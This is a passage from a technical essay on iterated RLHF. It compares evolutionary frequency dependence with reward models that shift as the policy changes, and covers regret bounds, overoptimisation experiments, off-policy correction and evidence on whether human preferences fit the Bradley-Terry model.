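Allowing mixed behaviour does not help. Suppose an individual plays hawk with probability q in a population whose average probability is p. Its advantage over the average resident is (q − p)(1 − 2p), and only q = 0.5 is evolutionarily stable. The function q − q² also peaks at 0.5, but it does not reliably rank the types. If only q = 0.2 and q = 0.7 are possible, its values are 0.16 and 0.21, so 0.7 would take over if selection maximised this function. In fact, each type can invade the other, and the population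 settles with 60% of its members playing q = 0.7, which makes the average probability 0.5. The function still describes the population as a whole, since p − p² is at its peak.

### How often the condition holds

Metz and Geritz restate the condition in terms of which types can invade which others. An optimisation principle exists if no two types can each invade the other, no two can each keep the other out, and no types beat one another in a cycle, provided ties are handled suitably. They propose this as the definition of frequency independence, so that selection is frequency-independent exactly when an optimisation principle exists. They judge such cases "exceedingly rare" in realistic models, so they define a weaker class of almost frequency-independent models and examine how far the usual results carry over.

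Rohr and Loeuille show that the condition can easily fail in the competition model. If evolution changes only r, it maximises both the growth rate in an empty habitat and the number of individuals. If it changes r and α together, it still maximises the number of individuals but not the growth rate, as with types 1 and 2 above. If the strength of competition depends on both the mutant's and the resident's traits, evolution generally maximises neither. For example, if two types compete less with each other than with their own kind, each can invade the other when rare. Rohr and Loeuille conclude that arguments from optimisation fail for most traits.

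Ecologists nevertheless often predict animals' traits well by assuming that those traits maximise some measure of fitness. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain this by noting that an evolutionarily stable type has the highest fitness in the environment it creates. A biologist who measures that environment in the field can hold it fixed, maximise fitness within it and find the type that lives there. The calculation does not predict what happens when the environment changes, such as under a new fishing regime, because the population's response changes the environment again.

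In iterated RLHF, the set of policies that the process could produce corresponds to the relevant environments. Win rates meet the analogous condition under Bradley-Terry preferences, which rank responses the same way against every policy, but they would not if preferences resembled hawk-dove payoffs. The theorem concerns only the sign of fitness, however, and with a KL penalty the optimum can change between rounds even if the ranking of responses does not.

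### Does selection still lead to adaptation?

Philosophers of biology disagree about how these results affect the idea that selection fits organisms to their surroundings. Birch distinguishes claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about individuals, and claims about where evolution stops from claims about its direction. The hawk-dove game contradicts both claims about the mean, because the mean payoff falls and is not at its maximum where evolution stops. The claim that individuals maximise their fitness where evolution stops still holds, but only given what the others do. When half the population are hawks, nobody can do better by switching unless others switch too.

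Even the conditional claim can fail for genetic reasons. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, while those with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia. If everyone had one copy, the best type, only half of their children would also have one copy, so the population could not stay that way. Mutations may eventually overcome such an obstacle, but Birch points out that this requires a stable environment over a long period, which theory alone cannot guarantee.

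The biologist Alan Grafen tried to justify the claim about individuals by proving links between Price's equation and the mathematics of optimal choice. His original proofs assume that fitness does not depend on frequency. Others have since proposed treating the population's make-up as part of the environment, but then the best behaviour may change each generation. According to Bourrat, Okasha argued in 2018 that Grafen's project neither covers frequency dependence nor deals satisfactorily with genetic constraints.

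Birch allows that selection can sometimes maximise fitness, and he recommends looking for maximisation principles that hold under stated conditions. If a trait turns out to be close to the best available, the special conditions for maximisation probably held in its past, and biologists can look for evidence of them.

Bourrat, by contrast, tries to recover a general link. He argues that if a type's fitness changes whenever its neighbours change, then fitness is not a property of the type, and it is hard to say how much of the type's reproductive success is due to selection. He therefore defines fitness over a "global population", an imagined set of infinitely many local populations with little movement between them. Each gene then meets every possible combination of neighbours, and its average effect hardly changes from one generation to the next. Populations also affect one another far more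 slowly than neighbours do, so over short periods the deterioration term is close to zero and mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance, as in Fisher's theorem.

The argument depends on local populations staying different from one another. If many isolated hawk-dove populations have shares of hawks spread evenly between 0 and 40%, hawks have an average advantage of 0.6. But hawks spread until each population approaches 50% hawks, and the average advantage shrinks to zero. Frequency dependence therefore disappears from the global view only if some process maintains the differences between populations. Bourrat accepts that the global measure cannot predict how any one local population will evolve, and that its value is generally unknown. A developer who retrains a single policy in iterated RLHF is following one local population, so the global measure would not predict how that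 policy changes.

Bourrat considers the objection that adaptation happens in local populations, where selection takes place. He replies that biologists usually use the word "adaptation" for structures, such as the lens eye, that appear in many groups that do not interbreed, and that they test claims about adaptation by comparing species. For example, polar bears and brown bears each tend to match the colour of their habitat, which suggests that selection against being conspicuous produced the difference. The same argument applies to mimicry, since a species that can produce mimics does better, other things being equal, than one that cannot. However, the ability to produce mimics is a different trait from being a mimic. Whether mimics or non-mimics do better within a population depends on their numbers, but having the ability to produce mimics can still be consistently better across species.

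Another objection is that the whole Earth is finite, so the environment deteriorates globally too. Bourrat concedes that the mean fitness of all life must stay near zero growth, but answers that organisms have become better at turning energy into living matter, as when photosynthesis evolved, and that such innovations can outpace the deterioration. On this reply, efficiency improves rather than fitness, just as the birds in the nest-site model get better at raising young while their growth rate stays at zero. Bourrat's case for long-run improvement therefore needs a measure of efficiency that keeps rising, and whether evolution maximises such a measure depends on the condition that Metz, Mylius and Diekmann identified.

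## Retraining as a better estimate of a fixed target

A reward model can change in every round while its target stays the same. If each response has a true reward and human preferences follow it, that reward serves as ψ in the theorem of Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, because it ranks responses in the same order whatever the policy. Retraining then aims to estimate that reward better, using fresh comparisons to replace extrapolation with data wherever the policy now samples.

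Bai and colleagues, who retrained for this reason, measured the estimation error directly. They split their comparisons into two halves, fitted a reward model to each, trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. Both halves came from the same judges and the same source of responses, so a change in human preferences cannot explain the gap.

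This explanation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with one reward function, r*, and do not change during the run. It also assumes that the reward model can represent r* and that the comparisons eventually cover the responses that could improve the policy. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formally assumes a fixed r* that is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response and belongs to a finite set of candidate functions.

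Retraining may not improve the estimate if the reward model cannot represent r*. Suppose the true reward depends only on length, and is 0 for a response of one paragraph, 1.5 for two, 2 for three, 1.5 for four and 0 for five. The reward model can only multiply the number of paragraphs by a constant. If the base policy writes one or two paragraphs, 82% of judges prefer the longer response and the fitted constant is 1.5. Training against this model pushes the policy towards five paragraphs. Once it writes four or five, 82% of judges prefer the shorter response and the fitted constant becomes −1.5, although no preference has changed. Pooling equal amounts of both datasets gives a constant of 0, which is no better. A model with a separate score for each length would fit r* from any comparisons that linked all five lengths.

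With a reward model that is too simple, then, the best available fit depends on the policy even when the true reward does not.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorists judge an online procedure by its regret. Regret is the sum, over T rounds, of the gap between the best achievable value of the objective J and the value achieved by that round's policy, with J computed using the true reward. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap shrinks towards zero.

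Chen and colleagues present a theorem of this kind for value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), a method published by Cen and colleagues in 2025. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a reward that is linear in known features. Among reward models that explain the comparisons about equally well, VPO favours those under which the best policy would score highest. A response that people have seldom compared may therefore get an optimistic score. The policy then generates that response, and new comparisons confirm or correct the score. Under these assumptions, regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on average regret per round.

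The bound includes a large constant factor, exp(2R + R/β), where R limits the size of the reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 160,000, and the bound on the average shortfall stays above 1 until T passes roughly 26 billion. Chen and colleagues also describe a refinement by Li and Yan that avoids such exponential factors in a simplified setting, where regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). At β = 1, regret grows as T^(2/3), so learning is slower than with √T regret.

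Exploration matters because a policy can abandon good responses too early. If 60% of judges prefer a certain style, it still loses its first three comparisons about 6% of the time. The policy may then stop using that style, and the comparisons that would have corrected the mistake never arrive. Zhang and colleagues warn that such errors can persist for many rounds, and a later section considers retraining that entrenches them. Their remedy is a bonus for pairs of responses unlike those that people have already compared:

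b(x, y, y′) = c · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ).

In this formula, ψ is the difference between the two responses' features, and V adds up the past comparisons in each direction of the feature space. (This ψ is unrelated to the biologists' function.) In a single direction, if V starts at 1 and each comparison adds 1, the bonus falls to a tenth of its initial size after 99 comparisons. For language models, the features come from the network's last layer. The method beat several earlier ones on benchmarks, but the proof requires the true reward to be linear in the features, and this isn't guaranteed for human preferences.

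Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a bonus is unnecessary under a KL penalty. Their procedure fits the reward model to all comparisons so far, adopts the closed-form policy for that model, and repeats. If the list of candidate reward functions contains the true one, regret over T rounds grows only as log T. From 100 rounds to 10,000, log T doubles while √T grows tenfold.

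The closed form explains most of this speed. It implies that a policy's shortfall on each prompt is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the best policy under the true reward. When the reward model's errors are small, this is about Var(error)/(2β), with the variance taken over the policy's responses, so halving the error cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. Suppose the base policy gives two responses equally often, their true rewards differ by 1, and β = 1. Estimating the difference as 1.2 gives a shortfall of 0.0037, and estimating it as 1.1 gives 0.00095. The squared error shrinks roughly as 1/t after t comparisons, so the total shortfall over T comparisons grows roughly as log T. Without the penalty, the policy would put all its probability on one response, and choosing the wrong one would lose the whole difference in reward.

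The penalty also keeps the policy sampling every response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed form multiplies each response's base probability by a factor between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β), so at β = 1 no response falls below 37% of its original probability. However, the regret bound contains the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At the weight of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, it would be e^1000, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful.

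Unlike common practice, the procedure draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the base policy, and it assumes that training reaches the exact optimum in every round. In simulations, Wu and colleagues found that it performed about as well as methods with more elaborate exploration. They also prove a similar bound for preferences that no single score captures, where the target is an equilibrium between policies.

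These theorems make the moving-estimate view precise, but they assume fixed preferences, so they are not evidence that real judges' preferences are fixed.

### Atari in 2017, Anthropic in 2022

Christiano and colleagues tested a variant of their method that gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. In this test, a program replaced the human judges and chose whichever clip earned more reward in the underlying task. It supplied 5,500 labels for each Atari run and 700 for each simulated-robot run.

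The variant did badly on Atari. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues explained that the situations the policy meets change as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. Early clips of Pong presumably show many missed balls and few winning shots. The program's preferences never changed, so the target was fixed and fresh comparisons helped only by improving the estimate of it.

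Their standard method made queries less often as training went on, so that the reward model would be good early but could still adapt to new situations. They also trained several reward models at once and asked about the clips on which the models disagreed most. Choosing queries this way resembles the exploration bonuses of the later theory, but it made performance worse in some tasks.

Bai and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment with people. Their first comparison favoured the policy from repeated rounds, but that policy had about 20% more data and better training settings. They therefore trained two new policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses. The second policy's reward model learned from about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the initial model,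 best-of-several samples, and policies that had been through RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

The result rules out the amount of data as the explanation. It does not isolate the value of the policy's own outputs, because only a third of the mixture came from RLHF policies and the best-of-several samples may account for some of the gain. Each run also drew its prompts for policy training from its own comparisons, so the prompts differed between the two runs.

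Bai and colleagues also tested their final reward model, trained on all the data, on held-out comparisons from each source. It predicted the judge's choice 74% of the time for the initial model's responses, 70% for best-of-several samples and 67% for responses from RLHF policies. They took this to mean that better responses are harder to tell apart. A fixed true reward would produce this pattern if the responses being compared became closer in reward. Under Bradley-Terry, a perfect reward model would be 74% accurate if every pair differed in reward by 1.05, and 67% accurate if every pair differed by 0.71. But accuracy would also fall if the model fitted the newer responses less well or if the judges had become less consistent, and the three percentages are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

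They noticed another problem with sampling from trained policies: RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, which narrows the range of what people compare. To counter this, they gave the crowdworkers several versions of the model at once, including snapshots from different stages of training.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Human comparisons are too expensive for trying many designs, so researchers often use a large reward model, called a gold model, in place of human judges. Smaller reward models are trained on its comparisons, and its score measures the true reward at every stage. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used this method in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* to study overoptimisation over four rounds.

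Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the policy 410 million. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the policy trained for 6,000 steps with a KL penalty weight of 0.0001. Wolf and colleagues repeated almost every configuration with eight random seeds. They varied which comparisons the reward model learned from, how they combined the reward models of successive rounds, and where each round's policy started.

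| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round, all rounds, or a sample of constant size from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Reward models | Latest, average score, lowest score, or average of the networks' weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, average and lowest score improved most |
| Starting policy | Base policy, previous policy, or a blend | Base policy was the most reliable |

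After a single round, the policy's gold score collapsed and became negative once its KL divergence from the base policy passed about 200. After four rounds, each restarting from the base policy, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on. Pooling all comparisons gave the highest scores, mainly at divergences between 50 and 200, and was already ahead in the second round.

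Pooling also gives the reward model more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the latest set, and earlier work had shown that larger sets reduce overoptimisation. The option that kept the sample size constant did only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone, which suggests that much of the benefit of pooling came from quantity. Most methods gained little after the third round, as one would expect when estimating a fixed target.

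Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round under every design. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold model's narrowed with each round but never closed. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the mismatch between the distributions fell at first, then grew again as the policy moved far from the base policy.

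Starting each round from the previous policy gave the worst results. The policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's own starting point gave steady improvement on average, and better results with the larger reward model, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover.

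A better reward model is not always enough to repair the policy. If the KL penalty is measured against the previous policy, the scores from successive rounds add up, so an early mistake stays in the total. Suppose response X is truly 1 point worse than Y, but the first reward model scores it 2 points better and every later model is correct. With β = 1, the total after two rounds still favours X by 1 point, which makes the odds of X over Y 2.7 times their value under the base policy. The odds return to the base value after the third round and fall to 0.37 times that value only after the fourth. A policy that restarts from the base policy reaches 0.37 in the second round. Wolf and colleagues also point to a loss of variety after prolonged training, which matters because a policy that almost never gives a good response seldom has the chance to learn that it scores well.

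The theorems on regret avoid this difficulty by assuming that each round's policy is the exact optimum relative to a fixed base policy.

### Correcting the reward model without new comparisons

If preferences are fixed, old labels remain valid, and it should be possible to reuse them for a new policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with importance weighting, a standard method for making data from one distribution stand in for data from another. They multiply each comparison's contribution to the loss by

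w = [π(y⁺ | x) · π(y⁻ | x)] / [π₀(y⁺ | x) · π₀(y⁻ | x)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the base policy to give one response and twice as likely to give the other, the pair counts six times.

In the example with paragraphs, suppose that 19 in every 20 of the base policy's pairs compare one paragraph with two, and the other compares four with five. The ordinary fit gives a constant of 1.3, which favours longer responses. If the new policy reverses these proportions, the weights are 1/19 and 19, and the same labels give −1.3. More generally, Ackermann and colleagues prove that when the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited data from the base policy may lead to the wrong policy, while a fit to weighted data approaches the best fit for the current policy.

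The formula assumes that preferences stay fixed. The full formula includes the probability that judges prefer y⁺ to y⁻ in both its numerator and its denominator. These two probabilities cancel only if judgments of a given pair do not depend on which policy is in use. If judges' standards rose as the model improved, some old labels would be wrong, and reweighting would not correct them.

Large weights are a practical problem because the error bound grows in proportion to the largest one. If the largest weight doubles, keeping the same bound takes about four times as many comparisons, and policies change so much in training that the raw weights can be extremely large. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. They also measured each new KL penalty from the previous policy, reasoning that the corrected reward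 model is accurate near that policy.

With an 8-billion-parameter gold model as judge, the method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about three or four percentage points. In a separate single-seed test, most of the gain came from letting the policy move further. Standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing the KL penalty's reference policy while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one correction of the reward model and 71.7% with two, so the reweighting added between one and four points.

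MetaRM also reuses the original labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, observed that after training, a reward model gave nearly equal scores to different responses from the new policy. Each update of their reward model first takes a trial step that spreads out its scores for the new policy's responses. It then computes, at that trial position, the change that would better fit the original comparisons, and applies this change to the parameters from before the trial step. The model therefore learns more from the original comparisons that also help it separate the new responses.

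Human judges compared each round's policy with the base policy on 100 prompts per task, and preferred the trained policy this often, ties aside:

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

The policy improved for three or four rounds without new human labels, so improvement over rounds does not require any change in the judges. Results on each task then fell. A drop of 4 points on 100 prompts could easily be chance, but GPT-4's ratings of the same tasks fell in the same rounds. Dou and colleagues concluded that the method has an upper limit that varies with the task. One likely reason is that the trial step rewards any difference between scores, regardless of which response scores higher. Only the old comparisons provide information about which response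 is better, and they become less informative as the policy moves away from them.

### Judges with a built-in score

A gold model gives each response a score that is fixed by construction, and it ranks responses by that score. The program that judged clips for Christiano and colleagues did the same with clips. Changing the policy in such a simulation cannot change a response's true reward, so the simulation cannot reveal a target that moves with the policy.

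Ackermann and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption in another test, in which GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the better response in each pair. Its choices need not follow any single score. The win rate rose from 57.0% with standard training to 70.4% with their method. But the judge was frozen, so its standards could not shift in response to the policy, and a win rate does not measure how well a single score would explain the judge's choices.

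Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds with a fixed target. The reward model still changed every round, overoptimisation kept returning, and some policies never recovered. The same observations in a real training run would therefore not be evidence that human preferences depend on the policy.

Studies with human judges have a different limit, because they measure whether people prefer the newer policy. A fixed true reward predicts that they will, but people could also prefer each new policy without one. With the cyclic preferences of the earlier example, a policy that moved from A to C, then to B and back to A would beat its predecessor 75% of the time at every step. Elo ratings from those three matches alone would show a gain of about 570 points, even though the policy ended where it began. Bai and colleagues measured progress against a common starting model, which protects against this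 error. A test for a fixed score would also check whether one set of ratings predicts the results of all pairings, including those between policies many rounds apart.

There was also turnover among the crowdworkers who judged the models, and their expectations may have shifted. Bai and colleagues found smaller Elo differences between their starting models than in an earlier experiment. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models sampled text, but suggested that it might also be because the workers had mostly been talking to better, RLHF-trained models before the test.

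## Reward scores that depend on which responses are compared

The theorems on fixed targets assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences do not follow it, the scores can change from round to round even when the judges stay the same, comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can give every response its own score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* by showing that the best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each response's win rate against the policy that supplied the comparisons.

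### What the best fit reproduces

Suppose a prompt has finitely many possible responses, the policy π assigns each a probability, and judges compare pairs sampled independently from π. Write P(z ≻ y) for the true probability that a judge prefers z to y. The best-fitting scores r make the judges' choices as probable as possible on average.

Take one pair, z and y, and let d = r(z) − r(y). The average log probability of the judges' choice is P(z ≻ y) · log σ(d) + P(y ≻ z) · log σ(−d). Its slope in d is P(z ≻ y) − σ(d), the true probability minus the predicted one. Changing r(z) affects every pair that contains z, and z meets each y in proportion to π(y). At the best fit, no small change to r(z) can help, so the slopes must average to zero:

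Σ π(y) · P(z ≻ y) = Σ π(y) · σ(r(z) − r(y)).

The left side is z's actual win rate against the policy, and the right side is the win rate that the scores predict. This equality is Proposition 2 in Munos et al. The fitted scores can mispredict individual pairs, as long as the errors for each response average to zero.

The right side of the equality depends on z only through the score r(z) and increases with it. The reward model therefore ranks responses by how often they beat the current policy's output, although this ranking is not an explicit training goal.

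### An example without a cycle

Suppose 60% of judges prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. A beats both of the others, so there is no cycle. Bradley-Terry scores cannot match these numbers, because the first two would imply that A beats C 93% of the time. The win rates and the best-fitting scores, with C's score set to zero, depend on the policy:

| Response | Win rate, policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | Score | Win rate, policy (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | Score |
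|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 1.81 |
| B | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | 1.56 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

When the policy mostly answers C, a response's score depends mainly on how often it beats C, and B does so more often than A. Only 2% of the pairs match A with B, so an error on those pairs adds little to the training loss. The fitted scores imply that A beats B 24% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If the policy mostly answers B instead, beating B matters most, and A scores higher. In general, A's win rate against the policy's responses minus B's is 0.1 − 0.4 · π(C), so A scores higher than B once C's probability is below 25%.

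Policy training can cause that change by itself. If the base policy is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and β = 0.5, training against the first set of scores gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.07, 0.75 and 0.17. Against this new policy, A wins 59% of the time and B 56%, so the next reward model ranks A first. Training against that model, again from the base policy, makes A the most common response, at 53%. Retraining therefore puts the response that beats both others on top. With more comparisons from the base policy alone, B would still have ranked first.

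The result depends on design choices in the training loop. With β = 2, C is at 68% after the first round, and B keeps the lead in every later round. Pooling can also delay the change. With equal numbers of comparisons from the two policies in the table, B still narrowly leads A in the best fit, 1.29 to 1.23.

Although the ranking of responses reverses, this example has a fixed policy score:

F(π) = (π(A) − π(B)) · (0.1 − 0.4 · π(C)) − π(C).

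F rises whenever a little probability moves from a lower-scoring response to a higher-scoring one, and it is largest when the policy always answers A. As in the cat-name example, the score of each response changes while the value of each policy stays the same. No such function exists for the cyclic preferences discussed earlier.

### When the scores have to change

Munos and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that the example is typical. If the best fit for some policy gets even one pair wrong, another policy with the same set of possible responses leads to different scores.

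To prove it, suppose the fit is wrong about how often y beats z. Let the new policy halve the probability of every response and give the freed probability to z. The old scores predict y's win rate against the old policy correctly but its win rate against z incorrectly, so they predict its win rate against the new policy incorrectly. By Proposition 2, the best fit to the new policy predicts this win rate correctly, so its scores must differ from the old ones by more than a constant.

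In the example, halving each probability in the first policy and giving the remaining 0.5 to B produces the policy (0.05, 0.55, 0.40). A's true win rate against this policy is about 0.60, but the old scores predict 0.41.

With a flexible reward model and unlimited comparisons, response scores in iterated RLHF are fixed exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The theorem covers only responses that the policy sometimes gives. The scores of all other responses, which in practice include almost every possible text, depend on how the network generalises.

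### When the ranking stays the same

A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, is enough to keep the ranking fixed. It requires that if one response beats another, it does at least as well as the other against every third response. Psychologists more often define it by requiring that, if A beats B and B beats C, the probability that A beats C is at least the larger of the other two probabilities. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, sets out a 1959 proof that the two definitions are equivalent. The example violates the condition, since A would have to beat C at least 90% of the time.

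Together with Proposition 2, this shows that the best fit ranks responses in the same order for every policy exactly when strong stochastic transitivity holds, provided that the judges are never evenly split between two responses. Neither paper states this result, and the derivation here is new.

Suppose the condition holds and y beats z. Then y does at least as well as z against every response, and better against z itself, because z only ties with itself. So y has a higher average win rate, and therefore a higher score, against any policy that sometimes gives z.

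Now suppose the condition fails, so that y beats z but z does better than y against some response w. The ranking of y and z by win rate then depends on the policy, because z ranks higher if the policy almost always answers w, and y ranks higher if it almost always answers z.

Exact ties need the proviso because of cases like one Ryan constructs. One response beats a second 75% of the time and a third 67% of the time, and the judges split evenly between the second and third. The third always ranks above the second, since it does better against the first response and equally well otherwise. Strong stochastic transitivity still fails, because it requires tied responses to do equally well against every other response.

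This is the counterpart of Metz, Mylius and Diekmann's condition that the better type be better in every environment, with the policy in place of the environment. In both cases, only environments that can arise matter, so the ranking may stay fixed during a particular run even if the condition fails. In the example with β = 2, C never becomes rare enough for A to take the lead.

Reward scores can change with the policy even when the ranking of the responses stays the same. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity holds, so A always ranks first and C last. If the policy almost always answers B, A's score is about 0.4 above B's. If it almost always answers C, the gap between A and B is about 1.8. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.25 in the first case and by 36 in the second.

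Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) prove in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* that some preferences satisfying strong stochastic transitivity are far from any that a single score per item can produce. They illustrate this with buyers who choose the car with much better fuel economy if there is one, and otherwise choose by comfort. These choices depend on both qualities in a way that a single score per car cannot capture.

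### Consistent judges who disagree

Preferences like those in the example can come from judges who are each consistent. Let A be an answer in bullet points, and let B and C be versions of the same answer in prose, with a small mistake in C. Suppose 60% of judges like bullet points and rank the answers A, B, C. Another 30% dislike bullet points and rank them B, C, A. The last 10% also dislike bullet points but miss the mistake, and rank them C, B, A. These shares give the probabilities in the example. Nearly all the judges prefer B to C, but they disagree about bullet points because that is a matter of taste.

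Disagreement among judges can also make majority preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues give a case with three judges who rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects judgments but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, the date, or the judge's instructions. They prove that when every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate. Their proof adds a small penalty on large scores, because the score of a response that wins every comparison would otherwise grow without limit.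 *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty.

This is the case of Proposition 2 in which the policy produces all responses equally often. In the example, the average win rates are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C. B wins the Borda count, although a majority of judges rank A first. With any other policy, the fit behaves like a Borda count in which each response appears on the ballot as often as the policy produces it. Putting more copies of C on the ballot helps B, because B beats C so often.

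Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count ignores how strongly each judge prefers one response to another. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model scores that information low, although it matters a great deal to the minority. They also point out that judges can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who rank A first in the earlier example claimed to prefer C to B, B would beat C only 30% of the time. B's average would fall to 0.40, and A would win.

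### How often real preferences break the conditions

Studies of choice disagree about strong stochastic transitivity. Shah and colleagues quote an analysis that rejected every single-score model it tested but found that strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". In *Moderate Utility* (2023), He and Natenzon cite a 1992 review that found frequent violations, and they argue that violations appear when some pairs are much easier to compare than others.

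In one of their cases, people in an experiment had to choose the larger of two rectangles. Two smaller rectangles had the same area, and a third was slightly larger. People chose the third 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. When comparing the two smaller rectangles, they chose each equally often, so strong stochastic transitivity would require the two percentages to be equal.

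Female túngara frogs choosing between recorded male calls chose B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84% and B over C in 69%. As in the example with bullet points, A would have a higher win rate than B if C made up more than about 46% of the calls that A and B were compared with, even though the females usually chose B over A.

He and Natenzon show that a weaker condition often still holds in such cases. If A beats B more often than not, and B beats C more often than not, then the probability that A beats C is higher than the smaller of those two probabilities, or all three are equal. This rules out cycles but allows the ranking of responses by win rate to depend on the policy.

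Cycles in an individual's choices seem to be less common than psychologists once thought. Regenwetter, Dana, and colleagues found that data from many studies designed to produce cycles were consistent with transitive preferences. A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent, but this doesn't happen very often with only three options. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) reports a simulation of populations in which each member ranked three responses consistently and the proportion of members with each ranking was random. About 6% of these populations had cyclic preferences overall.

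The largest test on chatbots uses 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed whether one score per model could explain these votes. Votes between closely related models were more lopsided than the scores implied. The log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted for versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. For instance, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

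Deviations of this size can break strong stochastic transitivity, but only slightly. Suppose model B scores 1 point above its own earlier version, C, and an unrelated model A scores 0.3 points above B. A beats B 57% of the time, but A beats C slightly less often than B does (79% versus 80%), because B and C are closely related. Correcting for relatedness barely changed the order of the leaderboard, and models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than the standard scores. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) had earlier found cycles among some of the lower-ranked models in 33,000 Arena conversations, although its rankings mostly agreed with Elo ratings.

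Bakshi and colleagues warn that their results do not directly test reward models, because an Arena score averages a model's performance over many prompts, while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. They hypothesize that the same problem affects reward models, since two responses from the same policy are about as closely related as responses can be. If so, the scores could also depend on how varied the policy's responses are. As RLHF makes responses more alike, judges would tell them apart more decisively and the fitted score gaps would grow, which would affect training like lowering β. Nobody appears to have tested this.

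When a language model replaces the human judge, its cycles can be counted directly. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a judge's three choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of answer triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, compared with 25% for random choices. Noise also produces cycles, so these figures do not prove that the judges' preference probabilities are cyclic. For example, a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly would produce a cycle about 13% of the time when comparing three answers scored 0, 1 and 2.

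*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) measured the preferences of 20 language models on questions from Quora and found that cycles were less likely in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the weaker models chose largely by the position of an option, which makes cycles more likely. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles may also arise because a model switches between several consistent rankings from one sample to the next. Pooling the samples can then create a cycle, just as pooling different people's preferences can.

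The evidence suggests that the Bradley-Terry model is a good approximation with systematic errors, but even small errors could matter for training when β is small.

### Comparing both responses at once

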